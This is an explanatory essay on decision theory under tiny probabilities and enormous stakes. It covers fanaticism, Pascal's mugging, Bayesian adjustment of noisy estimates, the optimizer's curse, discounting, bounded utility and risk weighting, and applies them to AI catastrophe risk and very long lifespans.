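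Nicholas Smith argues that no one can calculate probabilities exactly, so a reasonable decision rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the cut-off. If you may ignore probabilities up to ε, you may also ignore those up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version does less to avoid fanaticism than it may appear to, because for gambles with finitely many outcomes, he allows the cut-off to be lower than the smallest probability. Monton and Petra Kosonen argue that people not only may but should ignore small enough probabilities.

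A more technical objection is that unlimited value conflicts with basic principles of rational choice. A St Petersburg game that always pays one extra year is better than the ordinary game, but both have an infinite average, so comparing averages cannot show this. Many decision theorists conclude that it is irrational to place no upper limit on value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives the St Petersburg game a value of log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, so a 10% chance of playing is worth a tenth as much as playing for certain.

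This makes it possible to compare infinite gambles, but it does not remove the fanaticism, because any fixed fraction of an infinite value still exceeds every finite value. It also violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Rejecting fanaticism completely is difficult too. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that the intuitions against it, in their most general form, conflict with three plausible principles: preferences should not be circular, an option that is better in a very minimal sense should be preferred, and any outcome can be made better or worse. According to a summary of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he believes sceptics should instead become permissivists. A permissivist has no preference between some safe options and some long shots, and so is neither for nor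 against fanaticism.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a philosophy blogger responds to Beckstead and Thomas by denying that anyone has to choose. The blogger argues that decision theory is useful for ordinary stakes, and that people can set it aside without being irrational when enormous values lead to paradoxes. This advice is sensible for thought experiments about God and the devil, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, who would still need to know when to set the theory aside.

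### Whether the argument reaches transformative AI

Concern about AI does not depend on fanaticism if the probability of catastrophe is several per cent. The median AI researcher put that probability at 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and at 10% in the one published in September 2026. Even a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government that could remove a tenth of that risk would have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is high enough to take seriously without an unusual theory of rationality.

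On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe this century, so one person's $100 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance. If only the eight billion people alive today count, that $100 saves 0.008 lives on average, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of their 0.1%, it saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. With that higher chance, the case for AI safety work can succeed without counting future people, although the effect of $1 billion is still a guess.

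Someone who ignores very small probabilities might still dismiss a one-in-a-trillion chance. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers where they would draw the line. But if ten million people each refused to give $100 for this reason, they would together turn down a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, assuming the 5% risk. Wilkinson's reply to Monton is convincing because the small contributions add up to a probability that everyone takes seriously. Gregory Lewis used the example of crossing the road to point out that how small a risk looks depends on how broadly one defines the action.

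This defence does not work for the smallest probabilities. Russell uses Bostrom's figures to calculate that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. If all eight billion people each lowered the risk by this much, the total reduction would be less than one in 100 trillion. Accepting such a trade relies almost entirely on the number of future lives. Russell considers this a practical problem, because people already choose between preventing malaria and very slightly reducing the risk of catastrophes from AI, climate change or pandemics. Thornley replies that, for AI, the chance of making a difference is much higher than in Russell's example.

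Whether an estimate of a person's own lifespan requires fanaticism depends on how likely the long life is. Jurkovic imagined a 15% chance of living for billions of years, and the first section's worked example used a one-in-1,000 chance of living for a billion years. Neither probability is tiny. But even a chance of one in 2.8 million would account for half of the average lifespan in that example. People who would act on that chance need not accept fanaticism, but they need a reason to trust such a small number.

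The chain of swaps supports these estimates less than it seems to, because it requires lives of unlimited length. If nobody can live longer than 100 trillion years, the person who starts with 40 years can make only 12 of the tenfold swaps, which leaves an 89% chance of success. For the chain to reach a one-in-a-billion chance within that limit, each swap could lengthen the life by only about 1.4% in return for a 1% smaller probability, and refusing such a swap is hardly timid. Under the same limit, the St Petersburg game is worth only about 47 years.

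The argument about distant galaxies is harder to reject because its numbers are finite. It implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving slightly more than a billion lives is better than saving one life for certain, and estimates of humanity's future involve far more than a billion lives. Someone who rejects this conclusion must explain why people they cannot affect should influence their choice, or why each life in the gamble is worth less when there are more of them.

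## Correcting the probabilities of extreme outcomes

Someone can base every decision on expected value, however small the probabilities, and still reject most of the enormous estimates. They can argue that the probabilities used in those estimates are wrong, because a rough guess that something is worth a billion years deserves much less trust than a careful measurement.

### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

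In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars from three reviews with one that averages 4.75 from 200. The second is the safer choice, because three good reviews could easily be luck. At the time, the review site BeerAdvocate corrected for this by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

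The extra reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A sceptical prior makes extreme values improbable until strong evidence supports them. Karnofsky applies the idea to estimates of how much good an action would do, using mathematics that Amodei worked out for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations s and e, then

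adjusted estimate = (prior mean/s² + estimate/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of an action at 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The noisier the estimate, the closer the adjusted estimate is to the prior. Independent evidence reduces the noise. Nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 3, are as informative as a single estimate of 10 with an error of 1, so they raise the adjusted estimate from 1 to 5. Nine people repeating the same guess would leave it at 1.

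This adjustment also gives an answer to Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky assumes that a baseless claim of value X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so the mugger's offer is worth less the more he promises. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of multiplying a huge estimate by a small factor, such as 0.01%, to be cautious. With that method, the result still grows in proportion to the claim.

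Applying a sceptical prior to someone else's estimate can count the same doubt twice. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that estimators may already have lowered their figures because high values seemed implausible.

### How the shape of the prior changes the result

The reply's main objection is that Karnofsky's conclusion depends on an extreme prior. Under his normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 5 × 10^21 times less likely than the mean, which practically rules out exceptional opportunities in advance.

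Yet some such opportunities may exist. By the reply's rough calculation, a search for large asteroids costing about $100 million saved one existing life, plus one ten-billionth of humanity's future, for every $10,000 spent. That would be better value than international aid, at $1,000 per life, if one values humanity's whole future at more than about ten times the lives of everyone now alive. Scientists know roughly how often such asteroids hit the Earth, so this estimate has some evidence behind it. Karnofsky made the risks of advanced AI a priority five years after his post, so he evidently did not think his scepticism ruled out all such work.

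A heavy-tailed prior pulls extreme estimates back much less than a normal prior does. Under a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 falls only to 9.8, instead of 5. The next table uses Karnofsky's assumption about the mugger, that the error is as large as the claim. The two power-law priors are Student's t-distributions with 1 degree of freedom (the Cauchy distribution) and 0.5 degrees of freedom.

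| Claimed value | Normal prior | Power-law tail, exponent 1 | Power-law tail, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 430 |

With an exponent of 1, a value ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so the adjusted value stays the same however much the mugger promises. With a smaller exponent, the adjusted value grows with the promise, so he can get any amount he asks for by promising enough.

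A lognormal prior may seem more natural for lifespans because they vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose the prior for lifespan after a successful transition has a median of 100 years, and someone estimates a billion years. The spread of the prior and the error of the estimate are both standard deviations, measured in orders of magnitude.

| Spread of the prior | Error of the estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
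|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 316,000 years | 1.2 million years |
| 1 | 3 | 500 years | 5,400 years |
| 3 | 3 | 316,000 years | 48 billion years |

In the second row, scepticism works as Karnofsky intends. In the third row, the adjusted median is less than a thousandth of the estimate, but the adjusted mean is 48 times the estimate. The wide prior had a mean of about 2.3 trillion years, so even a claim of a billion years lowered the mean. A wide prior chosen out of modesty is therefore not a sceptical one.

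Ord and Karnofsky disagreed about the shape of the prior in the comments on GiveWell's post. Ord accepted that estimates need adjusting but said that the right prior for cases like the mugger is neither normal nor lognormal. Karnofsky thought these shapes were more reasonable approximations than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. The tables suggest that his argument about the mugger does depend on them.

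### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. That estimate is often one whose error happened to be positive, so the option's true value tends to be lower than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is right on average. In its example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

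Estimates of the effects of work on AI can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose a donor compares 30 projects that would all reduce the probability of catastrophe equally, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest estimate will typically be about 100 times too high.

Because of the curse, the highest estimates also tend to be the least reliable. If ten of the projects have errors of a tenth of an order of magnitude and ten have errors of a full order, one of the second ten will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time, although all 20 are equally good. The same can happen to someone who imagines many futures and builds an estimate around the one with the greatest expected value. Pessimists who look for the worst future are likely to overestimate how bad it is.

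Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate towards a prior before comparing them. Under the normal prior used above, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 falls to 1, while an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5 falls only to 2.4, so the second option is better. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who had published similar work, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of options to judge how far to adjust each one. The method works well when there are many similar options with known results, which is rarely true of plans to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe.

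The optimizer's curse still affects judgments made without explicit calculations. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons between charities also combine uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### The leverage penalty

Another kind of scepticism concerns how much influence one person can have. The economist Robin Hanson argued that if N people exist, only a few of them can be able to decide what happens to all the others, so the prior probability that any given person is one of those few should be roughly proportional to 1/N. Yudkowsky discusses this "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

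He wanted such a penalty because a preference for simple hypotheses is not enough. One standard prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But a few words can describe a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100), so the number of lives can grow much faster than the probability falls.

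A penalty this strong could make a person impossible to convince. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger who promises to save a googolplex of lives tears open the sky to prove his powers, and his victim still refuses to believe him. Later, the victim's colleague finds simple equations that explain all the data on dark energy. The victim rejects them because they would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone on Earth today too much influence.

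Yudkowsky replies that people can still believe in ordinary astronomical numbers despite the penalty. Suppose the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, and human eyes send the brain around a million bits per second. Looking around a room could therefore provide enough evidence, as long as very few people elsewhere have the same experiences. That condition might fail if, for example, simulations of the past made such experiences common.

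Under the penalty, no human could ever see enough evidence to believe that the mugger will save a googolplex of lives, but paying him can still have a high expected value. If seeing the sky tear open is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the chance that he will save N lives rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Paying him then saves a billion lives on average, however large N is. Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who pays while remaining almost certain that it will achieve nothing. He says that if he saw such evidence, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong.

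Without new evidence, a 1/N chance of saving N lives has an expected value of one life for every N, just as the adjusted value stayed constant under the power law with an exponent of 1. The sum of these values over ever larger N is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, but he calls the proposal weak and the problem wide open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that muggers are lying, but concedes that probabilities that shrink as the claim grows can still justify some long shots.

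The penalty does little to weaken the case for preventing an AI catastrophe. In Yudkowsky's example, most of the improbability comes from living so early in history, and people have good evidence that they do. The penalty also gives no reason to doubt that a person could live for a billion years, since Hanson's argument is about influence over others.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

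Doubt can also raise a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure is correct only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. If the report's figure were one in a trillion instead, the total would barely change. The 1% chance of error is negligible only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below one in ten million.

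A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their paper on the optimizer's curse because a simulation error had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment, although their general findings stood.

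Safety arguments in physics have contained flaws too. One analysis put the risk that an American particle accelerator would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

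*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is bound to be far greater than that. Additional independent arguments help more than a lower estimate from a single argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

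This correction hardly affects the usual estimates of AI risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If a calculation puts the risk at 10%, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is worthless and the true risk is 50%, the corrected estimate rises only to 10.4%.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can greatly change estimated lifespans. At Bostrom's annual hazard rate of one in 1,400, the chance of living even a million years is about 10^−310. But if there is a 1% chance that his model is wrong, and in that case a one in 1,000 chance of living a billion years, this adds 10,000 years to an average of 1,400. Gooen's 1% doubt about discounting changed his result in much the same way.

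But model error cannot justify a high probability for every strange claim. The chance of the outcome if the argument fails still has to come from a prior. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that people are sometimes wrong, but that raising the probability of every conceivable claim for that reason would push the total above 100%. For example, at most a million mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of one in a million.

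Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Yudkowsky doubts that such chances ever cancel exactly, which matters if the stakes have no limit. If the stakes are limited to a few billion deaths, a small enough imbalance has no practical effect.

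### What a prior for lifespans could rest on

These corrections are most useful for comparing estimates of different quality. They justify giving less weight to an unsupported claim of a billion-year lifespan, and more weight to the chance of error in a calculation that yields a probability of one in a billion. But a prior keeps extreme lifespans from dominating the average only if their probability falls faster than their length increases.

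The available records can support almost any prior, depending on which cases are counted. For inventions, Freitas-Groff used the formula 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases without the event. About 100 billion people have lived, and none is known to have reached 123. If all of them count, the chance that the next person lives a billion years is at most about one in 200 billion, which adds less than two days to expected lifespan. But they all lived without transformative AI, and if only people who have lived through a successful transition to it count, n is zero and the formula gives 50%, which adds 500 million years.

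Neither figure is a sensible estimate, and better data on ageing would not show which is closer to the truth. Such data could help settle whether people might live to 150, or whether treatments could stop ageing altogether, but would provide little evidence about how much less likely a lifespan of a billion years is than one of a million. Karnofsky preferred to rely on an intuitive prior built from experience, though he admitted that intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. For charities, that experience includes many projects whose results people could check, but nobody has comparable experience of life after a transition.

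## Changing how long lives are valued, or the rule for deciding

Someone who cannot justify a sceptical prior may have to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-year life. They can still keep that chance from dominating the decision by valuing distant or additional years less, or by replacing expected value with another rule. The gamble in the first section's worked example has a 45% chance of death, a 30% chance of 40 more years, a 24.9% chance of 1,400 and a 0.1% chance of a billion, with an average of about a million years. One way to compare the methods is to ask how many certain years would be exactly as good as this gamble under each.

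### Discounting later years

With a constant time discount rate r, a life of T more years counts as

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

discounted years. However long the life, the total cannot exceed 1/r, which is 33.3 years at a rate of 3%. Bostrom uses 3% as his middle rate, with 1.5% and 5% as alternatives. He means pure time preference, or caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. His models already include the risk of dying first, so a discount rate that also covered this risk would count it twice.

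At a discount rate of 3% a year, the gamble averages 15.3 discounted years: 7.0 from the 40-year life, 8.3 from the 1,400-year life and 0.03, or 0.2% of the total, from the billion-year life. That is as good as about 20 certain years, so a person should prefer Bostrom's baseline of 40. If the rate is below about 1.1%, they should prefer the gamble. The billion-year life contributes more than half of the total only if the rate is below about 0.0003%.

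People do care less about the distant future, and if the value of a life to someone depends on what they want, it is hard to call this a mistake. But a year feels the same to the person living it whenever it comes, and a teenager who gives no thought to being forty seems short-sighted, not just unusual in his tastes. A constant discount rate also has extreme consequences over long periods. At 3% a year, endless misery that begins in 500 years matters as much as about five minutes of the same misery now.

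Gooen gives a better reason to discount, which is that people change and may have little in common with their distant-future selves. This supports discounting for change rather than for time, and the discount can be very mild. If concern halves every 10,000 years, the worked example comes to about 359 discounted years, 4% of which come from the billion-year life. But this reason does not apply to estimates of humanity's future, because an impartial estimate must count the life of a person in 100,000 years even if they are in effect somebody else by then.

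Hyperbolic discounting, which Gooen used, values a year t years away at 1/(1 + kt), so a life of T years counts as ln(1 + kT)/k. With k at 3%, the worked example comes to 39.7 discounted years, equivalent to a certain life of about 76 years, and the billion-year life contributes 1.4% of the total. The gamble is now better than the baseline, although the discount for the first year is almost the same as before. The value of a life has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly with length that only extremely long lives matter. Replacing the billion-year life with one of 10^2500 years would raise its share of the total to 83%.

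Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds merely because time passes, which doesn't happen with a constant discount rate. Suppose someone can have one good year 100 years from now or two good years 150 years from now. With k at 3%, the later benefit is worth 0.36 and the earlier one 0.25, so they plan to wait. A century later, the earlier benefit is worth 1 and the later one 0.8, so they no longer want to wait. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then balks at the edge.

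There is, however, a reasonable case for a falling discount rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a constant rate suits only a known risk. It applies this to the Stern Review's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. If the yearly risk is uncertain, the average chance of survival falls more slowly, as it did in the earlier calculations with unknown hazard rates. If the yearly risk is exponentially distributed with mean k, the average chance of surviving t years is exactly 1/(1 + kt). This justifies a falling discount rate for extinction risk, but not for pure time preference.

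Uncertainty about whether to discount at all is more damaging. Giving a 1% weight to the view that all years count equally raises the figure in the worked example from 15 years to about 10,000. A similar concession overturned Gooen's first estimate.

### Valuing each additional year less

A person can also value each additional year of life less without discounting years for coming later. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Under this curve, someone offered a coin flip between death and a longer life should accept only if winning would multiply their remaining years by more than about 2.55. This fits his observation that few people would risk their lives to double their remaining years.

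The curve hardly weakens the tail when it is applied to undiscounted years. The three outcomes in which the person survives contribute 4.6, 53 and 4,571 units of value, so the billion-year life still supplies 98.8% of the total. The gamble is as good as living about 90,000 years for certain. With an exponent of 0.65, the most cautious that Bostrom considers, it is as good as 26,000 certain years, and the billion-year life supplies 96% of the value.

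With an exponent below about 0.43, a billion-year life would supply less than half of the value. But even with an exponent of 0.4, a life of 100 trillion years at the same probability would supply more than 98%. Any curve that keeps rising without limit has this problem, because some life is always long enough to make up for its small probability. Bostrom avoids it by applying his curve to years he has already discounted, so the discount rate limits how much even the longest life can count.

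A curve can also have its own ceiling. One example sets the value of T more years at

1 − e^(−T/1000)

which is 0.04 for 40 years, 0.75 for 1,400 and almost exactly 1 for a billion. The gamble is then as good as about 224 certain years, and 0.5% of its value comes from the billion-year life. More ordinary questions matter again. If the chance of death rises from 45% to 60% at the expense of the 1,400-year life, the gamble's value falls from 224 years to 91. Without the ceiling, the same change lowered the average by 0.02%.

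The result still depends on how quickly the curve approaches its ceiling. The 1,000 in the formula sets that speed, and nobody has measured it.

| Number in place of 1,000 | Certain years as good as the gamble | Share of value from the billion-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 224 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 353 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,361 | 74% |

Health economics cannot settle which curve to use. Bostrom reports that researchers have fitted both power curves and bounded curves to people's choices about length of life, and that power curves usually fit better. But those choices concern ordinary lifespans, and a billion years is about ten million times as long. Under both the power curve and the bounded curve with 100 in the formula, 80 years are worth 1.67 times as much as 40, yet a billion years are worth about 300,000 times as much as 40 under the power curve and three times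 as much under the bounded curve.

A reason for a ceiling must therefore come from elsewhere. Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that life past about 70 adds little because by then a person has had a full life. For a thirty-year-old, this would make the gamble only as good as 22 certain years. Bostrom's point that successful AI would remove the illness of old age also counts against this view. A ceiling at thousands of years avoids that objection but is harder to connect with human experience.

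A ceiling also has the general drawbacks of timidity, and it does not always stop small probabilities from deciding the choice. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains that as a life approaches the ceiling, ordinary improvements become almost worthless, while avoiding an early death stays valuable. Suppose someone will live 20,000 years unless a one-in-a-million accident kills them today. Under the curve with 1,000 in the formula, removing that risk is worth ten times as much as 100 extra years for certain, even if they would get those years whether or not the accident happened. Someone who counted expected years would value the extra 100 years 5,000 times as much as removing the risk.

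In the paper, Tarsney considers treating value as completely flat above some level, such as a trillion people living long and happy lives. That would remove most of the difficulty, but he finds it implausible that improvements beyond that level would count for nothing.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct method is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. A threshold of 1% removes the billion-year life from the worked example and leaves an average of about 361 years. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton defends the method by arguing that maximising expected value can give people a high probability of needlessly ending up poor and close to death.

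If a rule ignores outcomes with a probability below 1%, its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The 1,400-year life has a 24.9% chance. Splitting it into 25 lives that differ by a year or so gives each a probability just under 1%, so the rule ignores all of them and the average falls to 16 years. Treating "at least 1,400 years" as a single outcome instead gives it a 25% chance and an average length of four million years, which brings the overall average back to a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules that ignore states of the world below a probability threshold cannot avoid this dependence on description.

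Barrington adds that such rules make people indifferent to differences they should care about. Someone with a 1% threshold would pay nothing to reduce a 0.9% risk of death to one in a billion, and would not care how many people a disaster below the threshold would kill. A threshold also creates a sudden jump. If the chance of the billion-year life rose from 0.99% to 1%, and the chance of the 1,400-year life fell by the same amount, the average would go from about 350 years to ten million.

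*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests fixing this by combining neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. This brings the 25 similar lives back into the calculation. But it also groups the billion-year life with its nearest neighbour, the 1,400-year life, which restores the million-year average. The method therefore also needs a limit on how much lives in the same group can differ.

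*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) generalizes the difficulty. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a person needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to keep. The paper argues that one kind of procedure leads back to fanaticism. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that avoiding fanaticism leads to circular preferences.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold can even lead people to turn down something that can only help them. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of living 40 more years and a 0.4% chance of living 1,400, and will otherwise die now. A free treatment has an overall probability of 0.4% of turning the 40 years into 1,400, and does no harm otherwise. It raises the chance of 1,400 years to 0.8%, which is still below the threshold, so that outcome is ignored with or without the treatment. The average of the remaining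 outcomes is 20.08 years without the treatment and 20 with it, so under the threshold rule the person should refuse it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a repair that uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, but it does not help here because there is no tie.

Tail discounting, which the same essay describes, avoids these problems. It orders all outcomes from worst to best and removes a fixed share of probability from each end. Splitting an outcome into finer cases then makes little difference, because the cases stay next to each other in the order. With 1% removed from each end, the average in the worked example is 355 years.

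This method still lets a person's plans conflict with their later choices. Suppose someone is offered either 40 certain years or a 2% chance of a billion years and death otherwise. Removing the best 1% of outcomes leaves a 1% chance of the billion years, so they take the gamble. Now suppose they must choose before a coin toss, and tails means death whatever they chose. The gamble then has only a 1% chance of the billion years, which the method removes entirely, so they choose the 40 years. If the coin lands heads, they will want to switch to the gamble, and someone could charge them to do so.

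Tail discounting also does not justify ignoring extinction risk. According to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute, Kosonen argues that extinction is too likely to fall entirely within the ignored tail. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* makes a related point about voting, where a candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning and one vote shifts that chance very slightly. Most practical choices about catastrophes also slightly shift a moderate probability, and removing the tails does not remove that shift.

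A person might therefore want a broader rule, that a sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability, but Tarsney shows why this fails. Imagine 100 equally likely cases, in each of which you live 101 more years. Someone offers to add a year to your life in every case but take away 101 years in the first. You would gain a year for certain, with a 1% chance of losing 101 years. If you never let a 1% shift outweigh a sure year, you accept. They then make the same offer for the second case, the third and so on. After all 100 offers, you have 100 years in every case, one fewer than you started with.

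### Giving less weight to good luck

Risk aversion is one of four challenges to expected utility theory listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets a person give extra weight to bad outcomes without changing how much they value each year. Order the outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂ and so on, and let Pᵢ be the chance of doing at least as well as outcome i. The gamble's value is then

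u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, and a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as one in a million.

With r(p) = p² and each year counted equally, the gamble in the worked example is worth 1,097 certain years. The average has fallen almost a thousandfold, but the billion-year life still supplies 91% of the value, and if that life lasted a trillion years instead, the total would return to a million. With r(p) = p³, the gamble is worth only 29 years, less than the baseline. Beckstead and Thomas include risk-weighted utility among the approaches that can lead to timidity or recklessness. Which one results depends largely on whether the value of a life has a ceiling.

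The defence of such a rule is that someone can reasonably prefer one of two gambles with the same average if the other has far worse possible outcomes. But the extra weight on bad outcomes means that a long bad tail lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. In an ordinary average, a 0.1% chance of a billion bad years would cancel an equal chance of a billion good ones. With r(p) = p², the total is about minus two million years.

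The effect of caution also depends on whether people apply it to how the world turns out or to the difference their money makes. Suppose $1 billion of spending lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.999%, and eight billion lives are at stake. The expected number of lives saved is 80,000. Someone who applies r(p) = p² to how the world turns out gives extra weight to extinction, and should value the spending as highly as saving about 152,000 lives. If they instead apply the function to the difference their money makes, they square the one-in-100,000 chance of success and value the spending at less than one life. Tarsney argues that people should ultimately care about how things turn out, not about the difference they make, which would make caution a reason to spend more on preventing extinction.

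### Requiring only what dominance requires

Tarsney has also explored a much less demanding rule, which forbids choosing a stochastically dominated option but allows any other choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net, considers this rule alongside bounded utility and the discounting of small probabilities.

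The rule does not rank the two options in the worked example, because neither dominates the other. Forty certain years give a better chance of reaching 40 years, while the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 1,400.

The rule becomes more demanding when people count everything of value in the world, including what they cannot affect. Suppose the total number of lives elsewhere follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially on both sides. If its scale is b lives and b is large, a chance p of saving N lives dominates saving one life for certain when, roughly,

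p × (1 − e^(−N/b)) > 1/b

Suppose b is a million. A one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000 lives dominates, and expected value favors it too. But the part in brackets can never exceed 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance can't dominate, however many lives it might save. A person may therefore either take that chance or decline it.

This result is attractive because it requires people to take ordinary risks for the greater good, but not extreme long shots. But the boundary depends on how uncertain the background is. If b is 10^15, taking chances as small as about one in 10^15 can become compulsory, and estimates of humanity's future differ by far more than that. It also seems odd that ignorance about distant lives should determine whether someone must take a gamble here. A person who counts only their own years has no such background, so they may take the gamble or refuse it.

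### The rules compared

The table gives the number of certain years that would be as good as the gamble under each rule. The third column adds a 0.2% chance of a billion bad years, reduces the chance of death by the same amount, and counts any number of bad years as being as bad as the same number of good years is good. Among the rules that keep the billion-year life from determining the result, some rank the gamble above 40 certain years and others do not.

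| Rule | Worked example | With the bad tail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years | 1,000,361 | −999,639 | The longest lives decide |
| Constant discount rate of 3% | 20 | 20 | Misery in 500 years hardly matters |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 3% | 76 | 73 | Plans change as time passes |
| Power curve, exponent 0.74 | 90,000 | −87,000 | The longest lives still decide |
| Bounded curve, 1 − e^(−T/1000) | 224 | 221 | Very long lives, good or bad, hardly differ in value |
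| Ignoring outcomes below 1% | 361 | 362 | The answer depends on how one divides the outcomes |
| Removing 1% from each tail | 355 | 355 | Choices before and after a coin toss can conflict |
| Risk weighting, r(p) = p² | 1,097 | −4 million | Bad tails count for more, and good ones can still decide |
| Stochastic dominance | Either choice allowed | Either choice allowed | Many choices stay open |
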